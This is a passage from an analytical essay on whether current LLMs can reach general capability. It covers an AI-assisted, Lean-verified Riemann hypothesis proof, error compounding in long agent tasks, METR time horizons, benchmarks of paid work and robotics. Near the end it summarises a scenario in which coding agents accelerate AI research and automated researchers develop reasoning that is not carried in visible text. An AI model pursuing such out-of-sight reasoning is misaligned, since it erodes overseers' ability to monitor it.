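Patel raised a mild version of this in 2023, when he asked Dario Amodei why models that had memorised so much human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would have noticed some. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson made such a connection between two findings from separate medical literatures: fish oil makes blood less viscous, and people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn painfully cold, tend to have viscous blood. He proposed fish oil as a treatment. Swanson needed no new concept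 and no laboratory, so a system that has read nearly everything ought to be very good at finding such connections.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind sets a stricter standard for new ideas in *LLMs Can't Jump* (2026). Einstein described physics as an intuitive jump from experience to a set of axioms, followed by logical deduction from those axioms. Zahavy accepts that LLMs are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at deduction, but argues that they cannot make the jump. His example is Einstein's principle that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration. Neither the existing data nor logic forced Einstein to start from that principle.

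Richard Sutton's objection that LLMs cannot evaluate their own output applies here too.

### Mathematics before November 2026

The earliest evidence came from problems whose answers people already knew. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The problems take ingenuity, but because their answers were known, even a perfect score cannot show that a model has found something new.

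Open problems are a better test. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an LLM had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes as the first somewhat famous problem resolved by an LLM. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points give four such pairs if they form a unit square, and five if they form a rhombus made of two unit equilateral triangles. In July, Anthropic's best model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when a polynomial map can be reversed. In September, OpenAI applied a powerful model and millions of dollars' worth of computing to a group of problems, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. A week later it announced a solution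 to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) says he downloaded all the Lean proofs and confirmed that they were internally consistent, but understood none of them.

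The companies chose which of these successes to announce. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would be far more impressive if the model had tried a thousand problems than if it had tried a million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, who thought it had been reasonable to ask whether AI was solving the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Yudkowsky thought the proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled the question, because people had singled out that problem decades in advance.

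### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis describes how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard formula for estimating their number is off by only 38,263. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error for primes up to x never grows much faster than √x, which is a million when x is a trillion.

Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, which begins as the sum

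ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½. Each of these zeros adds a wave to the count of primes, and a zero with real part b gives a wave that grows roughly like x^b. A single zero with a real part of 0.75 would eventually make the errors far larger than √x.

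Claude had already tried the problem in the summer. It failed to prove the hypothesis but produced a smaller result about the function's zeros, which Anthropic calls an "unintended byproduct" of the request. The paper, Claude (2026), names the model as its author and credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Claude recommended that a human number theorist check the work, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, did so.

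Alpöge began his own attempt with Claude on 6 October. They made a breakthrough on 15 November by combining several methods and had a more general version a day later, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). On 20 November he released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page statement and no conventional paper.

### What people have checked

Lean can confirm that an argument proves the theorem written at the top of a file, but not that this theorem matches the famous one it is meant to state. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore lists four checks, which volunteers completed within about a day.

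1. The statement is right. The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had vetted its wording.
2. The code works. Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
4. The logic is valid. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with proofs of their own that they cannot accept a false one.

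Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled all 175,187 files and found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no one had assumed the hypothesis, or something equivalent to it, along the way. *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that he also verified a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. This version does not cover every kind of L-function.

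Little doubt remains that the theorem is true. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not yet accepted the proof, but its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, has pointed out that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

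### What Alpöge contributed

None of these checks shows who had which idea. Alpöge says he set the direction and found the right analogy, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

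Outsiders have only Alpöge's word for this division of labour. He has not published his prompts or said how much computing he used, and Anthropic declined to comment. Anthropic, his employer, went public the day before he released the proof, so it had a lot to gain from a story in which Claude did the hardest part. Alpöge says a cynical reading of the timing is wrong. Even if his account is accurate, Claude was working with an outstanding number theorist who had been preparing for this problem since he was a student. Nobody has shown that the same model would have succeeded with an ordinary user or on its own.

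### Where the new idea lay

The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov's method builds a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution, as (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at x = 2. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution counts ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions.

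Mathematicians use derivatives to detect repeated zeros. For example, (x − 2)³ and its first and second derivatives are all zero at x = 2. Whole numbers have no derivatives in this sense, which is one reason nobody had applied the method to the original problem.

Alpöge's substitute is a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each link serves the same purpose as one more repeated zero. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X links, which is a million links when X is a trillion. Alpöge says this suggestion alone is enough to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

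Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since set out the central argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. The argument connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, and constructs objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. These two requirements conflict. For example, the only whole number that is divisible by a million and lies strictly between −1,000,000 and 1,000,000 is 0.

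Stepanov's method, elliptic curves and theta functions are all well known, so most of the novelty seems to lie in how the proof combines them. This is more than mere recombination. In March 2026, before anyone had a proof, the mathematician Terence Tao said that solving the problem would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unconnected areas. Patel had asked why models never made such connections, and Alpöge and Claude appear to have found one.

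Large-scale search probably helped too. Alpöge said he "really was yoloing a lot" and that most of the code would turn out to be unnecessary (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of its original length. Anthropic has published a list of approaches with brief verdicts such as "no-go" and "all cancel". One, a "theta tower", is marked "no escape", although the successful proof also relies on a chain of theta lifts. A model can abandon dozens of such approaches, whereas a person might spend years on a few. But without the compute figures, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the success came from trying more approaches and how much from choosing better ones.

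### Has anyone learned anything from it?

Mathematicians disagree more about the value of the proof than about its correctness. Tao said "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did" and compared the approach to strip-mining, according to *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* in The New Indian Express. James Maynard of Oxford was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Kevin Buzzard, who works on formal proofs, said that for now "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

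Alpöge claimed that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later said this was a joke. Landymore gives the real figure as 60,000.

Tao's verdict may not last, because mathematicians began to extract the ideas within days. Rubinstein's exposition had reached 265 pages by 22 November but was still incomplete, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). On 2 December, Holtz published a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) that leaves one arithmetic bound unproved. The company Axiom Math has announced an extension to a wider family of zeta functions. This would be good evidence that the idea is more than a one-off trick, but it depends on three assumptions from outside the formal proof, and reviewers still have to confirm that these match the published theorems they represent.

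Rubinstein wrote his account with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, so the models are also helping people understand the result. If these efforts succeed, people will learn something from the proof, and Buzzard's complaint will apply only to the proof as it first appeared.

### Why mathematics suits these systems

A fast checker makes it worthwhile for a model to produce many ideas, even if most are wrong. Suppose only one in a thousand of a model's attempts is right. HeadTopics reports that one of the programs that checked the 17-million-line proof took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. At that rate, it could check a thousand proofs of that size in 54 hours. A biologist who needed a week to test each idea, one at a time, would take 19 years to test a thousand.

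The checker also avoids a weakness of LLMs, which work statistically and can accept an argument that merely sounds right. Lean's kernel, the small program that does the checking, applies fixed logical rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls this older style of computing "hyper-literal and remorseless". Sernau's team could cut almost the whole proof without fear of breaking it, because the checker would have caught any mistake. Developers can also use the checker's results as rewards in training.

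*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that this may be mathematics' "Move 37". The Go program AlphaGo played that move in a 2016 match, and experts at first took it for a mistake. The comparison is apt partly because results can be checked in Go as well. The rules determine who has won, so a program can try strange moves and find out whether they work.

### A discovery with no automatic check

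Biology has no equivalent of Lean. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, according to Reuters. A research group in Copenhagen responded that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reports in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

Laboratory work can show whether the enzymes do what Anthropic says, but not whether the idea was Claude's. If Claude had the group's findings in its context, it may have repeated their idea, or it may have added a step they had missed. To tell these apart, someone would need a full record of what Claude received and when. It would also help to see whether the same model makes the same proposal without the group's findings. Until then, the enzyme system is poor evidence for either side.

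Mathematics has this problem too, since checking a proof in Lean does not show whose idea it was. But the Riemann hypothesis had no known proof for Claude to copy. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on one without AI and had shared a draft with other mathematicians months earlier. Mowshowitz, however, describes it as a distinct approach that is far from ready. In biology, unpublished results sit in laboratories worldwide, and a model that seems to have discovered something may have been given the result.

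### What is left of the prediction

The claim that LLMs can only restate or rearrange known results has proved false in mathematics. Unless Alpöge has badly misdescribed the work, Claude supplied essential steps in proving the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, and some of those steps were in areas where he lacked the expertise to supply them himself. A sceptic can still say that Claude recombined existing ideas, and so far that looks roughly right, but being limited to recombination matters much less than it seemed to, because a new combination was enough for the proof.

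Patel's question is therefore out of date for mathematics but still a good one for medicine. A model should be able to find more medical connections like Swanson's, but somebody has to test each one on patients.

Sutton's objection still partly holds. The proof convinced mathematicians because Lean verified it, and Claude's own opinion of it mattered very little. Since the current paradigm includes tools, this is not an obstacle in fields that have a checker. In other fields, a model has to judge its own ideas or wait for slow and expensive evidence, and none of these results shows that it can judge them well.

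None of this counts against Zahavy's argument, because Riemann supplied the question, the axioms were fixed in advance, and Alpöge chose the approach. Nobody asked Claude to decide a field's starting points, which Einstein did. Claude came closest to choosing its own question in the summer, when it failed to answer the one it had been given but produced another result.

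## Do agents hold up on long tasks, paid work and physical tasks?

Claude could make thousands of mistakes while proving the Riemann hypothesis because the proof checker Lean caught them. Most work has no such checker, and one unnoticed mistake early in a long job can spoil everything after it. Yann LeCun has argued since 2023 that LLMs are fundamentally prone to this problem because they write one token at a time, and every token is another chance to go wrong.

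### Do errors compound?

LeCun's argument fits in one line. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

according to the slides quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. The same formula works for the steps of an agent's task. If p = 1 − e is the chance of getting a step right, success falls to half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps.

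| Chance of getting a step right | Success over 100 steps | Steps until success falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

In a thread copied in *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepts that training can make the error rate e smaller, but says it cannot eliminate the problem. That is true of his formula, but the formula sets no limit on how small e can get. Cutting e to a tenth makes the feasible task ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a test of single steps would show an improvement in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% as a gain of less than one point. Progress could therefore seem to be slowing while agents finish longer and longer jobs.

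The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that the system never recovers from one. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but asks whether real systems with a checker obey these assumptions. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

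An agent's ability to recover from mistakes makes a large difference on long tasks. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of going off track at each step. If it can never recover, its chance of still being on track is 37% after 100 steps and almost zero after 1,000. If it instead has a 20% chance of noticing and repairing the mistake at each step while off track, its chance of being on track settles at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or about 95%, however long the task is.

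This works only for mistakes that the agent can undo. It can restore an old version of a file, for example, but it can't unsend an email. If one mistake in a hundred is irreversible, the chance of avoiding all irreversible mistakes still halves about every 7,000 steps.

### When mistakes breed mistakes

Errors can also make later errors more likely, which is worse than LeCun assumed. Sinha and colleagues found this with a simple task whose only difficulty should be its length. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned common five-letter words numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best one in this part of the experiment, Qwen3-32B answering without reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

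To find out why, the researchers replaced each model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, models with over 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect, so the length of the text did not explain their decline. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and making the models larger did not help. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It may come from pretraining, which teaches a model to continue the pattern of a text, and a text with many mistakes usually goes on to contain more.

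Reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The setup also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped by making them work out each turn afresh. For models that didn't reason, deleting old turns helped, but prompting them to check their own answers did not fully fix the problem.

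Reasoning models could also do much more in a single turn. At a success rate of 80%, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, could add at most six. By LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one fatal error in 10,000 additions.

LeCun said that a solution would require models that do not generate text token by token. These models still generate text that way, and they improved through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, both part of the current paradigm. However, adding numbers is far easier than doing a job, where mistakes are often harder to notice than a wrong sum. An agent with a calculator would not need to do the addition itself. The turn-by-turn score also gives no credit for correcting an earlier total, so it doesn't measure how well models recover from mistakes.

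### How METR measures the length of a task

Real tasks don't divide neatly into steps, so METR measures their length by how long a skilled person takes to complete them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate where it has no reliable times.
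2. It puts a model in an agent wrapper and runs it six times on each task.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. It reads off the times at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. These are the 50% and 80% time horizons.

The curve has the form

chance of success = σ(β × log₂(h/t))

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch index, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's average β is about 0.6. With that value, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds at 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is only 12 minutes.

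The hour in a one-hour horizon is the time a person would need for the task. The agent is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. Its even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

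In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated its figures with a larger set of tasks. The table shows that series, together with later additions.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
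| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR's January estimates implied that agents' time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In March, METR corrected an error that had inflated recent models' figures by up to 20%, so the values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may be a little high.

### Why the longest horizons are uncertain

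METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. To estimate the length at which a model starts failing half the time, METR needs many tasks near that length and longer, and it has few that long. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks even at lengths of one to four hours, the range in which the leading models improved during 2025. A single success or failure there changes the success rate by 7 percentage points.

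The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is better established than any single horizon estimate.

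A steady doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, may not mean steady progress in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the recent growth more impressive than the early growth.

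METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Progress on automatically checked tasks was still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse when the work required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

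### Horizons in other fields

METR's main tasks are mostly software work. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) tested whether the trend holds elsewhere by estimating horizons from nine existing benchmarks and, for Tesla's self-driving system, from different data.

| Field | 50% horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | Doubling every 2–6 months |
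| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |

Over five years, doubling every four months multiplies a horizon by about 33,000, while doubling every 20 months multiplies it by eight. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but it warned that benchmarks may favour tasks on which AI improves fastest. The benchmarks included few tasks from management or nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States.

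The estimates are also rough. Many benchmarks publish only one overall score, so METR had to assume that β was the same as on its own tasks. For video questions, a horizon made little sense because models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones. A question about an hour-long film may depend on only a few moments in it, so a longer film need not require more steps.

### Why are the 80% horizons so short?

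Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve than METR's in Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He assumed that an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of human working time, which is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. The chance of success is then

2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon. The agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

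Under the model, the 80% horizon should always be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about one-seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any one of them can make the whole attempt fail, and that agents are not very good at recovering.

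Claude Opus 4.5 fits the constant-risk model badly. On METR's older set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant risk, its 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes, and it would have completed about 94% of 27-minute tasks rather than 80%. It was therefore much less reliable on short tasks than a constant risk would predict from its 50% horizon. It may also be more reliable than predicted on very long tasks. At four times its 50% horizon, or about 19 hours, a constant risk gives a 6% chance of success, while METR's type of curve drawn through the two measured points gives 31%, but almost no tasks are long enough to check this.

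Ord gave up the constant risk in February 2026 after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve,

exp(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the time scale and k describes how the risk changes. A constant risk corresponds to k = 1, and values below 1 mean that the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton got about 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for people, as Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports. A k of 0.6 gives a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons. Opus 4.5's ratio would require a k of about 0.48, yet Hamilton's estimate for it was similar to those for other models, and Ord says he is puzzled by this.

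A falling risk could support the sufficiency view, because it might mean that agents which get through the early stages have understood the task and can correct their mistakes. But Ord had already pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve. Suppose that at every task length, an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. The risk is constant within each task, but averaged over all the tasks, the 50% horizon is about 118 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. GPT-5 succeeded every time on some tasks and failed every time on others, which fits this explanation well.

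Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's cannot show whether an agent's risk of failure falls, stays constant or rises during a task, because all three can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task give more information. If an agent succeeds at half of the two-hour tasks, two runs of the same task might both succeed 25% of the time, if every run has an independent 50% chance of success, or 50% of the time, if the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others.

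Under Zhao's model, if the risk of failure stays constant during a task, the chance of succeeding in both of two runs of a one-hour task equals the chance of succeeding in one run of a two-hour task. In METR's newer data, for a typical leading model, the chance of succeeding in both one-hour runs equals the chance of succeeding in one run of a task lasting about 1 hour 26 minutes. Taken at face value, this means the risk rises during a task, as it would if mistakes led to more mistakes.

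That result depends on assumptions that nobody can check with these data, and in the newer set it disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that METR timed with people. A rising estimate could also mean that a task taking a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an AI. The safest conclusion is that the fall in success does not show whether agents recover from mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths and deliberately introduce errors.

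Someone who needed an agent to succeed four times in five could have given Opus 4.5 about half an hour's work, compared with five hours' work at a 50% success rate. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 80% horizon was doubling about as fast as the 50% horizon. If both continue to double every three to four months, the 80% horizon will reach Opus 4.5's 50% horizon after 10 to 14 months. Jobs that need 99% reliability are harder to judge, because Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon 20 times shorter than METR's curve does, and the two fit the available data almost equally well.

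### Does this carry over to real work?

METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do a professional's day of work. Its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and the people it times are new to the project, like freelancers or recent hires. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and they score substantially lower when someone judges the whole result instead of running automatic tests on it.

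Time horizons calculated from AI companies' internal data are much shorter than the benchmark trend suggests. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their agents complete tasks of different lengths for their own researchers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than projected.

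Part of the difference comes from whose working time is measured. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast as the people METR pays. Sixteen minutes of an OpenAI researcher's time could then equal 160 minutes on METR's scale, which would reduce the gap from 33 times to about three. Staff may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, these are AI companies using their own models for software and research, where agents should perform best.

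### Tests based on paid work

Three benchmarks come closer to ordinary jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects projects that freelancers were paid to complete, such as product animations, architectural drawings and video games. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) covers occupations from the US government's official list. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests whether an agent can use ordinary desktop software to carry out a long office task.

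| Test | Tasks | Grading |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, with the client's brief and files | People judge whether a client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's |
| Agents' Last Exam | Over 1,000 tasks in 55 fields, developed with more than 250 experts | Programs or judges compare the agent's files with a hidden reference |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 workflows, with a median human time of about 1.6 hours | An automatic evaluator checks the final result, with separate scores for complete and partial success |

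The freelance projects took people about 29 hours on average. When Mazeika and colleagues published the test in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of them, even though such systems could already complete software tasks lasting hours. Many of the projects require the worker to see or hear whether the result is right, and a client won't pay for an animation in which the product changes shape halfway through. The score is from before the large improvements of 2026, so it is weak evidence of what today's agents can do.

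In June 2026, agents fully completed less than 1% of the hardest tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* on average. This average covers many combinations of models and wrappers, so the best combination may have done better. According to *AgentTime* (2026), graders give partial credit from 0 to 1, but only a score of 1 counts as a full pass. An agent that got 95% of the way through every task would therefore have a pass rate of zero. Some employers would be happy with such an agent because a person could finish the last 5%, but others would have to check all of its work to find what was missing.

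*OSWorld 2.0* helps explain where long jobs go wrong. Its workflows span several programs, and some require the agent to ask a simulated user for information or permission. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists the types of failure it examines: losing track of a constraint, mishandling information found along the way, missing something the screen doesn't show, and failing to check the result. An agent can make any of these mistakes while performing each click correctly, so they differ from the slips in LeCun's formula. For example, an agent filling in an expenses form might enter every figure accurately but forget that the manager had excluded travel.

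The original OSWorld had much shorter tasks. According to *Where's my ten minute AGI*, people took a median of 112 seconds per task and scored about 73%, while the best agents in 2025 scored a little over 40%. In most official tests of the new version, agents use only the mouse and keyboard, but *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a wrapper that can also run commands and scripts. An employer would normally allow both, so a test restricted to the mouse and keyboard may underestimate what an agent could do at work.

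More recently, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on a separate test of multi-step workflows, in results reported at its launch. This suggests agents can now do a substantial share of such work but still fail too often to do it unsupervised.

### Capability and deployment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who study the limits of AI, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that automating work takes more than a capable model. Companies also have to build products around the model, make them reliable, decide who is liable for mistakes and reorganise jobs. Factories similarly gained little from electric motors at first, and the large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to change the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly.

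This argument limits what adoption figures can show. If few law firms use agents in 2028, the agents may be incapable, or the firms may be waiting for insurers and regulators. Slow adoption alone would not refute the sufficiency view. Wide adoption would not confirm it either, because a company can use an agent widely for a few narrow tasks.

The three tests of paid work remove most of these obstacles. The agent already has the brief, the files and the software, and no insurer or manager has to approve its use. Low scores therefore reflect what agents can do, not how slowly organisations change. High scores would remove that doubt about capability but would not weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, Newsroom America reports.

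### Robots and cars

LeCun expects LLMs to do worst in the physical world, and slower progress there at first seems to support him. He often notes that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Tesla has data from millions of cars, yet its system was improving at only about 0.6 doublings a year when METR examined it. Mistakes also compound more harshly in physical work. A robot that gets each movement right 90% of the time completes seven in a row only 48% of the time, and it can't undo a mistake such as breaking a glass.

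But Tesla's system is not an LLM agent, so its slow progress doesn't show that LLMs in particular lack something. It may show only that driving is hard and requires extreme reliability. Waymo carries passengers without a driver in several American cities. In a 2025 study covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo researchers reported 85% fewer crashes causing serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers. Waymo prepares detailed maps of the areas it serves, so this success is weaker evidence about unfamiliar places, where LeCun expects failure.

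Household robots are a more direct test of LeCun's view. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside its training data. It ran on π0.5, a model pretrained on images and text and then trained further to control robots. The robot often made mistakes, but it did some of what his view suggests such systems shouldn't be able to do. His remaining objection is that reliable work would need a system that predicts the effects of its actions.

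The LeWAM robot, which uses LeCun's approach, has not settled this either, because Balestriero compared it only with other JEPAs. A convincing comparison would test that robot and an LLM-based one on the same jobs in the same unfamiliar kitchens, with the same amount of robot data. If the LLM-based robot kept failing at long tasks while the other improved, LeCun would have good evidence that his approach provides what LLM-based robots lack.

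Defenders of the sufficiency view can also reply that their prediction doesn't cover physical skill. General capability, as defined at the start, covers intellectual tasks, and a person who cannot move may be able to do those. An agent that could do any office job but not load a dishwasher would therefore qualify. *Agents' Last Exam* leaves out physical industries for a similar reason. OpenAI's charter is less clear, because "most economically valuable work" might include nursing, construction and driving.

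The reply works better for manual skill than for understanding of the physical world. An engineer who never touches a tool still has to foresee that a bracket will bend or that a mechanic won't be able to reach a bolt. If LLM agents can't make such predictions, they will fail at some intellectual work too. The two kinds of skill can be hard to separate even in office work on a screen. METR noted that inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined in the original OSWorld study, so the agents often chose the right action but failed because they clicked in the wrong place.

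## Could today's systems find any missing ingredient themselves?

An agent that can't reliably fill in an expenses form might still be useful for AI research. If agents speed up that research enough, they could help find whatever today's systems lack. It would then matter much less whether today's systems can reach general capability as they are.

The AI Futures Project makes this argument in its scenario *AI 2027*. As Observer summarises it, coding agents accelerate research, research accelerates the next generation of models, and those models become better coding agents. This loop depends on very strong coding agents maturing into research agents with a better understanding of experiments, which Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* identifies as a key assumption. In the scenario, thousands of automated researchers then discover a way for models to think and remember without putting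 everything into text. The argument therefore requires today's design to be good enough at AI research to help produce its successor, even if that design can't reach general capability itself.

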